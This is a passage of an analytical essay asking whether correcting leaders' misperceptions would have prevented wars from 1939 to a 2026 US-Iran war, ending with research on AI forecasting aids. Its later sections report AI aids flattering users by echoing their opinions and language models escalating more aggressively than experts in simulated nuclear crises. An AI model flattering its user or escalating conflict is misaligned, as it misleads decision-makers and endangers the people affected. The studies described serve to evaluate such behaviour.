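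Jervis thinks that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him much earlier, when the balance of forces favoured them and they might have won fairly quickly. By the counterfactual test, the appeasers' error did not cause the war, because correcting it would only have brought war sooner. The error may still have led to millions of deaths, since the test covers only whether there would have been a war, not how long or deadly it would have been. Jervis adds that an early victory might have left a difficult peace, especially if the Germans and others had still thought Hitler fairly harmless.

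He also thinks that Hitler would have been more dangerous if he had understood his opponents, because he could have found a way to fight on better terms. Suppose Orla has already decided to take Tarn's port by force, and wrongly believes that Tarn's ally will stay out. Because the ally will join in, Orla has a 30 per cent chance of winning if it attacks now and a 60 per cent chance if it prepares for another year. Correcting Orla's belief about the ally persuades it to wait, which doubles its chance of winning but does not prevent the war.

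Jervis therefore judges that the war would have come even if either side had seen the other more clearly, since both preferred fighting to making the concessions that peace required. He says that almost the only account of Hitler in which the Western powers could have deterred him is that of the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who portrayed him as an opportunist whom Western leaders had misled by giving way. If Taylor is right, Hitler's doubts about British resolve helped to cause the war, and early firmness might have prevented it.

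Jervis asks what leaders would have done in 1914 if they had foreseen the whole war, but for 1939 he asks only what they would have done if they had understood each other. This difference may partly explain why he reaches different verdicts on the two wars. If Hitler had foreseen the defeat of 1945, he might have held back, though he might also have waited or chosen his enemies differently. Restraint would be less likely if Hitler preferred a gamble to a safe bargain, as Fearon suggests he may have.

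Foresight would also have affected Hitler's opponents. Few people expected Germany to defeat France in 1940. If French leaders had foreseen this, they would have had a strong reason not to declare war in 1939, and Hitler would then have been freer to act in the east. Foreseeing the harm a war will do is much more likely to prevent it when both sides want to avoid that harm than when only the defenders do.

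### Japan's decision in 1941

The Japanese leaders who decided to attack the United States in 1941 overestimated their chances, because they believed the Americans would accept defeat in a limited war. But Jervis, drawing on work by the political scientist Scott Sagan, argues that they did not need to expect victory to decide to attack. To avoid war they would have had to give up their domination of China, which by their own values was equivalent to sacrificing the nation's survival. Victory would have put Japan in the first rank of nations and preserved its values at home.

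Jervis also suggests that a bleak outlook can make leaders too optimistic about a war. Leaders who see no acceptable diplomatic settlement and expect their military position to get worse may exaggerate their chance of winning now because they want to believe that a solution exists. If this happened in Tokyo, Japan's predicament partly produced the false hope of a limited war, and correcting that hope would not have removed the predicament.

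Suppose victory was worth 100 to Japan's leaders, defeat 0, and withdrawal from China only 5. If a more accurate view of American resolve had cut their estimated chance of victory from 40 per cent to 10, they would still have attacked.

A more accurate view of defeat could have mattered more. By 1945 Japan had lost its empire, many of its cities were in ruins, and foreign troops were about to govern it. If its leaders had foreseen this and valued defeat at −100 instead of 0, they would have needed about a 53 per cent chance of victory to justify the attack. But this calculation assumes they saw withdrawal from China as much better than a ruinous defeat, and the Japanese army refused to accept a complete withdrawal.

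## Whether correct beliefs would have prevented recent wars

The Iraq War of 2003 is the best documented of the recent wars. After the Iraqi government fell, American interrogators questioned Saddam Hussein and his aides, and researchers have used millions of pages of captured Iraqi records. Russia and Iran have opened no such archives, so outsiders have to judge what their leaders believed in 2022 and 2026 from journalism, leaks and the two governments' actions.

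### What Washington and Baghdad believed in 2003

American leaders wrongly said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Charles Duelfer, a former United Nations weapons inspector, led the American search for these weapons after the invasion. According to PBS (2004), his report said that Saddam "chose" not to possess militarily significant amounts of them between the 1991 Gulf War and the invasion. But Duelfer wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that Saddam had expected to rebuild his arsenal once Iraq's relations with the rest of the world improved. American leaders were therefore closer to the truth about Saddam's intentions than about his weapons.

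The historian Samuel Helfont explains in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (2023) that Iraq had helped to create the false belief that it still had banned weapons. After the Gulf War it promised to give up these weapons but hid some of them. When inspectors caught it lying, it destroyed the rest in secret and kept no records, so it could not later prove that they were gone. American officials took each new admission about its old programmes as evidence that Iraq was still hiding something. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls this the "cheater's dilemma". Cooperating brought Saddam no relief from sanctions, and he eventually stopped.

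Harmless Iraqi actions then began to look suspicious. American intelligence intercepted orders to clean a site before inspectors arrived, and in February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the intercepts to the United Nations as evidence of a cover-up. The captured records show that Iraqi officials were worried about residue from a programme that had ended long before.

Scholars disagree about why Saddam did not do more to remove doubts about whether Iraq still had banned weapons. Duelfer wrote in The Foreign Service Journal that Saddam stayed ambiguous to keep Iran off balance. Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had feared an Iranian invasion, and an Iraqi general spoke of "deterrence by doubt". Helfont replies that nobody has found such a strategy in the Iraqi records. He adds that the general later withdrew the phrase and said Western media reports had influenced him.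 In a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told his officials, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

Helfont thinks an explanation by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz is better supported. The agency that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam from coups. Opening it to inspectors would have risked exposing it to American intelligence, which worked with the inspectors and was trying to overthrow him. Koblentz's account seems more likely because records of what Saddam told his subordinates in private are better evidence than what prisoners told their captors. If Koblentz is right, the misunderstanding was also harder to fix. A leader who is only bluffing a neighbour can stop, but Saddam might have lost power in a coup if he had satisfied the inspectors.

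Saddam misread the Americans too. Duelfer writes that Saddam's government assumed the last superpower must be well informed, and made critical decisions about inspectors in 1998 believing the Americans knew the weapons were gone. According to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, a former CIA officer whom an Iraqi official contacted shortly before the invasion said the Iraqis "really thought they could cut a deal". Acheson made a similar mistake about China in 1950.

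In *Chronic Misperception and International Conflict* (2011), Duelfer and the political scientist Stephen Dyson conclude that neither side would have chosen this conflict if it had known all the relevant facts about the other. They draw on Duelfer's access to decision-makers in both countries, including the debriefings of Saddam's senior officials.

### Lake's case for bias

The political scientist David Lake had long defended rationalist explanations of war, but in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) he concludes that they cannot fully explain the 2003 Iraq War. He accepts that the commitment problem was real, since Iraq could not credibly promise to stay disarmed. He argues that the two sides could not solve it partly because the Bush administration already believed Saddam was uniquely evil, and partly because Saddam was addressing several audiences at once. Lake does not think private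 information was an important obstacle. He argues that each government had deluded itself, and he calls for a new behavioural theory of war to explain why.

In a reply to his critics on the blog The Duck of Minerva, he argues that everyone in the administration was absolutely convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, so the administration was not weighing an uncertain danger. He also thinks it grossly underestimated the cost of the war, because it defined success as removing Saddam and did not consider the anarchy that might follow. FPRI's *How America Misunderstood Iraqi Politics and Lost the War* (2023) likewise argues that American planners completely misjudged Iraqi politics and how quickly the country could become a democracy.

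Lake suspects that the omission was deliberate, because an honest estimate would have weakened public support for the war. If so, the omission was partly deception rather than misperception, and some officials already knew what a better forecast of the occupation would have shown but preferred not to discuss it.

### Debs and Monteiro's case for uncertainty

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, political scientists at Yale, think a theory that doesn't assume bias can account for the war. In Fearon's theory of preventive war, power shifts by itself, as when one economy grows faster than another. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state chooses whether to invest in weapons that will make it stronger later, and its rival may not be able to see that choice.

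A simplified version of the model, with invented figures, shows how a war can follow. Suppose that Tarn can secretly build a weapon but must give up 10 to do so. If Orla does nothing, Tarn gains 20 from the weapon and Orla loses 100 in power. If Orla attacks, it loses 20 and Tarn loses 80, and the attack always removes the weapon. If Orla could see whether Tarn was building, it would attack only if Tarn built. Tarn would therefore not build, and there would be peace.

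If Orla cannot see whether Tarn has built the weapon, neither state can settle on one policy. If Tarn never built, Orla would never attack, so Tarn would gain by building, but if Tarn always built, Orla would always attack, and Tarn would do better to stop. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. Orla does equally well by attacking or holding back when the chance that Tarn has built is one in five, because 0.2 × 100 equals the 20 that an attack costs. Tarn does equally well by building or not building when Orla attacks half the time, because a weapon worth 20 with an even chance of surviving is worth 10 on average, which equals the cost of building it.

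So four in five of Orla's attacks will hit Tarn when it has built nothing, even though Orla's estimate of the danger is exactly right. Debs and Monteiro call this kind of attack an "accidental" preventive war and think the Iraq War was one, according to a commentary on the blog The Duck of Minerva.

Orla should attack whenever the probability that Tarn has a weapon is greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from the weapon. Debs and Monteiro use this logic to explain the timing and target of the Iraq War. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders more afraid of what a nuclear Iraq might do and less confident that their intelligence agencies would notice a threat in time. They did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme, because it could have inflicted heavy losses on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons.

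Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, reject Lake's claim that American officials were certain. In their account, officials could not rule out that Iraq was rearming, or be sure of detecting it later. They accept that both sides held misperceptions but do not count these as causes, because they argue that the war could have happened without them.

Some of their own evidence counts against their account. They describe the invasion as the model case of the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which treats an unlikely disaster as if it were certain. A rational government may attack over a 1 per cent danger only if the disaster would be at least a hundred times as bad as the war. A government that acts as if the danger were certain is making a worst-case inference, because it ignores the probability.

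Leaders may also misjudge the cost of a war. If Orla's leaders thought an attack would cost 20, they would attack whenever they put the chance of a weapon above 20 per cent. If occupying Tarn raised the true cost to 60, they should attack only above 60 per cent. At an estimate of 40 per cent, they would go to war because they had underestimated the cost of the occupation, even if that estimate was sound. Washington Monthly objects that occupying and democratising Iraq was part of the plan from the outset, and that it is not clear how the theory explains this.

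### Whether the truth would have kept the peace in Iraq

Knowing in early 2003 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction might not have kept American leaders from going to war. On Debs and Monteiro's theory, Saddam might still have started a secret programme the following year, and peace would have been guaranteed only if the United States could also have been sure of detecting it. Lake's account gives a different reason for doubt. The administration could have learned more than it did, but its view of Saddam shaped how it read the evidence, and that view might not have changed even if it had learned that he had no such weapons.

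Inspections resumed in late 2002 and partly tested the belief that Iraq had weapons. Inspectors found no significant weapons programmes, even at sites that the CIA had told them to search. An official who began 80 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons, and who thought that a round of inspections would miss them 30 per cent of the time, should have been only 26 per cent sure after two independent rounds found nothing. An official who began equally sure but thought that Iraq could fool the inspectors 90 per cent of the time would still have been 76 per cent sure after the same two rounds. National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice took a view closer to the second, warning against drawing conclusions from such findings in a totalitarian state. Her view was defensible because Iraq's government had fooled inspectors before, but it meant that inspections could do little to change the mind of anyone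 who shared it.

The historian Joseph Stieb argues that most American leaders were not looking for information. His article *The Icarus Trap*, in War on the Rocks, reviews Steve Coll's 2024 history of US-Iraqi relations. Before the inspectors returned, these leaders had already decided to remove Saddam, and President Bush agreed to inspections mainly to win support for a war. Some officials wanted to show other states that sponsored terrorism what might happen to them, and some hoped to establish democracy in the Middle East. Stieb adds that American allies misread Iraq in much the same way but did not insist on such strict proof of disarmament, so the shared error cannot explain why American policy was so much harsher.

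Stieb concedes that perfect knowledge might in theory have prevented the Iraq War. The weapons were also the public case for invading, and without that case Bush would have found it harder to persuade Congress and Britain, whatever his own reasons. Correct beliefs about both the weapons and the occupation would probably have prevented the invasion, but correct beliefs about the weapons alone might not have. The captured records provide strong evidence about Iraqi beliefs, but they cannot show what Bush would have done.

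Correcting Saddam's error would have done less to prevent the war. If he had understood in 2002 that an invasion was coming and that the CIA believed he had weapons of mass destruction, he could have opened everything to the inspectors earlier. But he had no such weapons to hand over, and Stieb thinks any new revelations would only have confirmed that Saddam could not be trusted.

### Russia's plan for a short war in Ukraine

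Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 with fewer than 200,000 troops, too few to control a hostile country of about 40 million people. Airborne troops landed near Kyiv on the first day. Two days later the state news agency RIA Novosti published, apparently by mistake, an article celebrating a Russian victory. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, a 2022 study by Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues for the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that Russia planned to complete the invasion in ten days.

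Few people could have corrected the plan, because President Vladimir Putin told very few officials that he had decided to invade. At a televised meeting three days before the invasion, he humiliated his foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, who had hesitated over an answer. That treatment would have discouraged others from raising doubts. Western and Ukrainian officials have blamed Russia's security service for promising Putin that Russian forces would be welcomed in Ukraine, but the service's reports remain secret, and it may have been telling him what he wanted to hear.

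A larger circle of advisers might not have helped. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn't just one man making call?*, Joshua Kertzer applies his group experiments to Ukraine and doubts that deliberation would make Putin less willing to take more risks after early failures. But the volunteers in those experiments were free to disagree, so the experiments did not test whether a committee does better than a ruler whose advisers fear him.

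Other governments made different mistakes. American intelligence correctly predicted the invasion but expected Kyiv to fall within days. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, later told the Senate that he had been wrong to question Ukraine's will to fight. French and German intelligence were sceptical that Putin would attempt a full invasion, partly because it looked so damaging to Russia. They estimated that damage more accurately than Putin did, which helped lead them to misjudge what he would do. President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine publicly played down the danger in January, but he was trying to prevent an economic panic, so his statements are weak evidence of what he believed.

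Putin might have attacked Ukraine even if he had expected a long war, depending on how he saw the alternative. Suppose he valued control of Ukraine at 100 and peace at 20. A quick victory would bring losses of 10, for a net value of 90. A long war would win territory worth 30 but bring losses of 60, for a net value of −30. If he put the chance of a quick victory at 80 per cent, the expected value of war was 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 30, or 66, which is more than the value of peace, so he would attack. At 20 per cent, it was −6, so he would not. But if he thought that peace meant losing Ukraine to the West for good, and valued that at −40, he would have attacked whatever the chance of a quick victory, because even a long war would be better than peace.

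Those who attribute the invasion to Russia's fear of the future point out that Ukraine's army had been improving since 2014 with Western training and weapons. This could have created a commitment problem, since a stronger Ukraine would have had less reason to respect any deal it made while weak. In *How States Think*, Mearsheimer and Rosato judge the invasion a rational attempt to stop Ukraine becoming a Western bulwark on Russia's border. An accurate view of Ukraine's strength would have made the trend look more alarming to Russia, but it would also have made an immediate attack look less likely to succeed.

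Others emphasise Putin's aims. In an essay of July 2021 he described Russians and Ukrainians as one people, and in September 2022 Russia claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions. Reuters reported that month that, as the war began, Putin's envoy Dmitry Kozak had told him of a provisional deal to keep Ukraine out of NATO, and that Putin had rejected it. The Kremlin denied this. If the report is right, fear of NATO does not fully explain the attack, because Putin could have removed much of that fear without fighting.

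A correct estimate of Ukrainian resistance would probably have prevented the attempt to seize Kyiv in February 2022, but it is less likely to have ended the conflict. Russia had been fighting in eastern Ukraine, directly and through local forces, since 2014, and Putin might have chosen a smaller offensive or prepared longer for a large one. He also kept fighting after the first plan had failed and the losses were obvious. That shows how much loss he would accept once committed, though he might not have started the war if he had expected it.

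### The American war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran by surprise and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Donald Trump had said the war would be over within six weeks. Six months later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Six months in, Iran's regime stands, U.S. goals remain unmet* (2026), the Iranian government had survived under Khamenei's son and effectively controlled the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) reported that an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members had died.

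The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026) identifies several assumptions that seem to have misled the administration. Trump may have counted on the Iranian government collapsing too quickly to block the strait. Some officials thought Iran could not close it without stopping its own oil exports, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called "economic suicide" in 2025. They also appear to have expected allies to help reopen it. American planners had prepared mainly for mines, which would have blocked Iranian tankers too. Iran instead used missiles and cheap drones, which could threaten other countries' ships while sparing its own.

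Past experience partly supported the officials' view. Iran had backed down in 2011 after President Barack Obama secretly warned Khamenei not to interfere with the strait, and it had left the strait open when American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Dennis Ross, who served under Obama, concluded from 2011 that Iran would not risk its leadership's survival for the strait. An attack that killed the supreme leader, accompanied by a call for revolution, removed this reason for restraint. Anyone who still expected Iran to hold back had misread its leaders' situation rather than their motives.

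The correct view was available before the war. Ross said that American officials in war games thought of the strait first "every single time". Ynet, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard warned Trump days before the attack that Iran would probably try to close the strait, and that killing Khamenei could produce a more hard-line government. Military leaders warned of casualties and strained weapons stocks. But senior aides and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, also told Trump that Iran was at its weakest in decades.

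The White House says Trump knew Iran would try to block shipping and that the administration was prepared, but CFR's *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* counts the lack of preparation for the closure among the war's avoidable mistakes. The international security scholar Monica Duffy Toft, in *Trump misread Iran in a classic case of 'overconfidence'* (2026), treats the war as the latest example of leaders trusting their confidence instead of understanding the enemy. Chatham House's *Trump asked questions of Iran when he did not know the answers* (2026) also says he did not consider foreseeable risks. The Online Citizen commentary *Sounds good to me* (2026) argues that Trump was not mainly misled, because his hawkish instincts on Iran were long-standing and his own.

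The attack could have had a motive that involved no error. If Iran was unusually weak in early 2026 and likely to recover, its opponents had a reason to act before it recovered, much like the declining state in Fearon's account. That reasoning would still hold only if war was likely to achieve something. How badly the administration misjudged this depends on its aims, which were inconsistent. Trump called for the government's overthrow, but the Stimson Center notes that this was not among the four military objectives the defence secretary set out days later. Those concerned Iran's missiles, missile production, navy and nuclear weapons. Bombing destroyed much of the navy and badly damaged the missile programme.

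Trump had promised to avoid costly wars in the Middle East, and he might well have held back if he had expected a long war and a closed strait. He had received a forecast close to that and attacked anyway, so an accurate warning could have prevented the war only if he had believed it. Even then, Israel might have attacked alone, as it had at the start of the war of June 2025.

Iran's beliefs are much harder to judge. Its Revolutionary Guard rehearsed control of the strait in mid-February, which suggests that it took the threat of war seriously. Nobody outside the government knows whether Iran's leaders expected the attack, thought Trump was bluffing, or would have made larger concessions if they had foreseen it. It is also unknown how much weight Trump gave the warnings, what the full American plan was, or whether there was ever a settlement that both sides would have accepted and kept.

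Misjudgement may have started the war but may not be what keeps it going. By August each side had seen much of what the other could do and endure, yet The Philadelphia Inquirer reported widespread doubt that Trump would lift sanctions however much Iran conceded. This is a commitment problem. The two governments signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 23 November that talks were stalled and both sides were still exchanging strikes.

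### Able Archer, 1983

In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner two months earlier, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Since 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had been ordering its officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack.

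Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, reported that Moscow had sent its stations an urgent, false report of an alert at American bases during the exercise. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and there is evidence that they prepared nuclear weapons for use. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews American intelligence, concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

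American intelligence agencies had instead judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war and were partly using talk of one as propaganda. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles uses Warsaw Pact archives to argue that Soviet commanders knew Able Archer was an exercise and did not fear that it would turn into an attack. The KGB reports are also poor evidence of what their writers believed. Gordievsky said that officers in London were sceptical of the danger but sent alarming details because Moscow had asked for them.

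The alert does not prove that Soviet leaders feared an attack, because a cautious army might raise its readiness during a rival's large exercise without expecting one. If they did fear an attack, correcting that belief would have removed their main reason to strike first. President Ronald Reagan seems to have taken the possibility seriously. In his diary that November, he wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody intended one.

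Better information on the American side might have been dangerous. Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. The 1990 review found that American officers had acted correctly, but on instinct and without knowing how alarmed the Soviets might be. A commander who knew more about the Soviet alert might have raised the American alert level to match, and the Soviets could have taken that as confirmation of their fears.

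| Case | Main error | Would correcting it probably have prevented war? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq 2003, American side | Believing that Iraq was or might be rearming, and underestimating the cost of occupation | Probably, if leaders had corrected both beliefs; uncertain if only the first | Strong on Iraq's weapons, moderate on what Bush would have done |
| Iraq 2003, Iraqi side | Assuming that Washington knew the weapons were gone and would make a deal | Probably not by 2003 | Moderate to strong on Saddam's beliefs, weak on the American response |
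| Ukraine 2022 | Russia's expectation of a quick Ukrainian collapse | Probably the attack on Kyiv, but perhaps not a smaller or later offensive | Moderate on the plan, weak on Putin's reasoning |
| Iran 2026 | American hopes of a quick collapse or surrender, and of keeping the strait open | Possibly, but Trump had received accurate warnings | Moderate on the warnings, weak on what Trump and Iran's leaders believed |
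| Able Archer 1983 | Possible Soviet fear that an exercise was cover for an attack | No war occurred; correcting a real fear would have reduced the danger | Disputed |

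## Tests of AI advice in forecasting and crisis decisions

A better forecast could have prevented some recent wars only if the leader who received it had acted on it. President Trump attacked Iran days after hearing that Iran would probably try to close the Strait of Hormuz. An AI reasoning aid would therefore have to both judge events well and improve its user's judgement. Large tournaments now compare AI forecasts with those of the best humans. Trials of people using AI are smaller, and their participants have been students, cadets and volunteers, not heads of government.

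### How well AI systems forecast

A model can seem to predict a past event well because its training data included the outcome. According to *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), telling a model to pretend it does not know the outcome does not reliably prevent this. The best tests therefore use questions whose answers are not yet known.

Language models did much worse than expert forecasters in 2024 on ForecastBench, one of these tests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the best human forecasters.

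Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI system, 62.8 for an ordinary person and just over 61 for general-purpose models without special tuning. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and someone who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would score 50. You could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to a list of events that all then happened. Your Brier score would be (0.689 − 1)², or about 0.097, while the ordinary person's 62.8 corresponds to about 0.138. (The Canadian intelligence analysts scored 0.074, but on different and perhaps easier questions.)

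The leading system, from the firm Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still trail them by at least this much by chance about 41 per cent of the time.

*Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, argues that the comparison is unfair. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. The AI systems are answering newer questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty, and it admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

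Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. Some ForecastBench questions come from these markets. When GPT-4.5, an older model, was given the market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Dominus (2026), writing on a forecasting forum, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August had reliably beaten the market price. But the superforecasters had not beaten it either. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the prices in busy markets. Combining its forecasts with the prices still gave better results than the prices alone, so the system must have contributed something the prices lacked.

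Whether an AI copies its forecasts from market prices matters more in a crisis than in a tournament. When a government is secretly considering an attack, traders do not know about it, so there may be no useful price to copy.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a test that avoids some of these problems. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and many AI systems answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus hid the professionals' answers from the AI systems. It then compared the combined forecasts of the professionals and of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports the latest round. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

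| Season | AI team's score against the professionals | Were the professionals clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

Individual AI systems did worse than the team. Nine of the ten professionals beat every one of them in the spring, and four did so in the summer.

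An AI system also won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July the site's forecasters had given this a 15 per cent chance that summer. The cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, despite working with a firm that builds AI forecasters.

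These contests cover much more than war. Geopolitics was one of 17 categories of Metaculus questions for spring 2026, and a typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver. Still, the best AI systems forecast much better than ordinary people, and Friedman found that officials were about as overconfident as the public, so these systems would probably also beat most officials on questions that public information can answer. De Neufville says an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take a human forecaster a week, which could matter a great deal to a government with two days to decide.

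### Forecasting the result of a decision

A leader in a crisis wants to know how a rival will respond to a particular action. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of this kind than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. In November 2026 the researchers still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters at such questions, and would not guess whether the systems were better than an average intelligent person.

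Even an accurate answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose half the crises between Orla and Tarn are severe and half are mild. Severe crises lead to war 50 per cent of the time and mild ones 5 per cent, whether or not Orla mobilises its army. Orla mobilises in 80 per cent of the severe crises and 10 per cent of the mild ones. War then follows 45 per cent of the crises in which Orla mobilises and 13 per cent of those in which it does not, because Orla mobilises mostly in severe crises. If Orla's leaders ask how likely war is if they mobilise, 45 per cent is the correct answer, but they may wrongly conclude from it that they can avoid a war by not mobilising.

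The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI systems can separate causes from warning signs. Researchers can return to a saved position, change a single decision and play on, a counterfactual test that historians cannot run on real events. A game is much simpler than a real crisis, but if AI systems confuse causes with warning signs in Freeciv, they will probably do so in real crises too.

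A crisis adviser also has to revise its estimates as news arrives. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites EvolveCast, a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that models revised their forecasts inconsistently and usually too little. Human groups in the experiment by Wayne and colleagues were also slow to revise their estimates of an adversary's resolve. If newer models still revise too little, an AI aid would reinforce the group's error.

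### How people use an AI forecast

*AI-augmented predictions* reports an experiment in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult an AI assistant. Some had an assistant that followed superforecasters' methods, and others had one that the researchers had deliberately made overconfident. Both groups were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than a control group, whose weaker model gave no numerical predictions. When the analysis excluded one question with unusual results, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41 per cent and the overconfident one by 29 per cent.

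Even a flawed assistant helped, perhaps because talking a question through makes people think harder about it, whatever number the assistant gives. But the models are now several generations old, and six questions are too few to show how people's forecasts would change across the range of problems a government faces.

A smaller and more recent study suggests that the benefit depends on how people use the AI. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, analysed the forecasts of 77 people in Berkeley, California. They worked in teams of three on live prediction-market questions about economics, business and international relations, but each person entered a separate forecast. Some teams had no AI help, and the others used one of four models, ranging from a small version of Llama 3.1 to the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro. Ming then grouped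 the AI users by how they had worked with the model.

| How people made the forecast | Number of people | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Took the AI's answer with little further thought | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone | – | 0.055 |

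The people with AI help had an average score of about 0.136, hardly better than those without it. The nine who used AI to check a guess did worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50 per cent every time. The nine who reasoned with the AI did slightly better than the models alone.

Ming did not assign people to these ways of working, so the differences may come from the people themselves. Those who reasoned well with the AI scored much higher on tests of intellectual humility, curiosity and perspective-taking. Among people without AI, the humble and curious ones also forecast better, so those who reasoned well with the AI might have done well without it. Ming calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one that will assign people to ways of working where feasible.

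If people learn by reasoning with an AI, an aid that gives them a finished answer may deprive them of that benefit. Harford similarly argues that forecasting is often valuable because it forces experts and decision-makers to think a problem through together. In a side experiment, Ming gave 30 other people a model that asked them questions instead of giving answers. Thirty per cent of them reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21 per cent in the main study. But those who would have copied an answer did no better than people without AI, and users rated their satisfaction with the model at only 1 or 2 out of 10. A president who disliked an aid that much would probably stop using it.

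### When an AI agrees with its user

Ming writes that the people who used AI to check a guess used it to "crystallize, rather than challenge" their own reasoning. They may have asked leading questions or ignored answers they disliked. The AI may also have told them what they wanted to hear. Astral Codex Ten warns that a model may work out a user's opinion from earlier conversations and repeat it back. Ming did not measure whether the models flattered users, so the study does not show how much of the bias came from the AI.

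Flattery could turn a small amount of optimism into a large one. Suppose the leaders of Orla and Tarn each put their own side's chance of winning a war at 55 per cent. If the war would cost each side a tenth of the prize, they can still find a settlement. Each leader then asks an AI aid who will win, and each aid says that the leader's own side will. If an aid were independent and right 80 per cent of the time, a leader who heard this would be justified in raising the estimate to

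(0.55 × 0.8) / (0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2) = 0.44 / 0.53 = 0.83.

But if the aid agrees with whoever asks, its answer provides no evidence and the estimate should stay at 0.55. Leaders who treat its agreement as evidence will end up with estimates that add up to 166 per cent, far too high for any settlement. They could protect themselves somewhat by getting the aid's estimate before giving it their own, though an aid that stores earlier conversations may already have theirs.

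Researchers could test an AI aid for flattery by checking whether its answers change when the user first states an opinion. They could also ask it opposite versions of the same question, as Friedman did with officials.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Forecasting tournaments score only accuracy, while crisis games also test how players act on their forecasts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The seven scenarios included a dispute over resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

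On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the other side could not tell that this was an accident. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also built this difficulty into their game.

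Payne also summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and could not properly account for differences between opponents.

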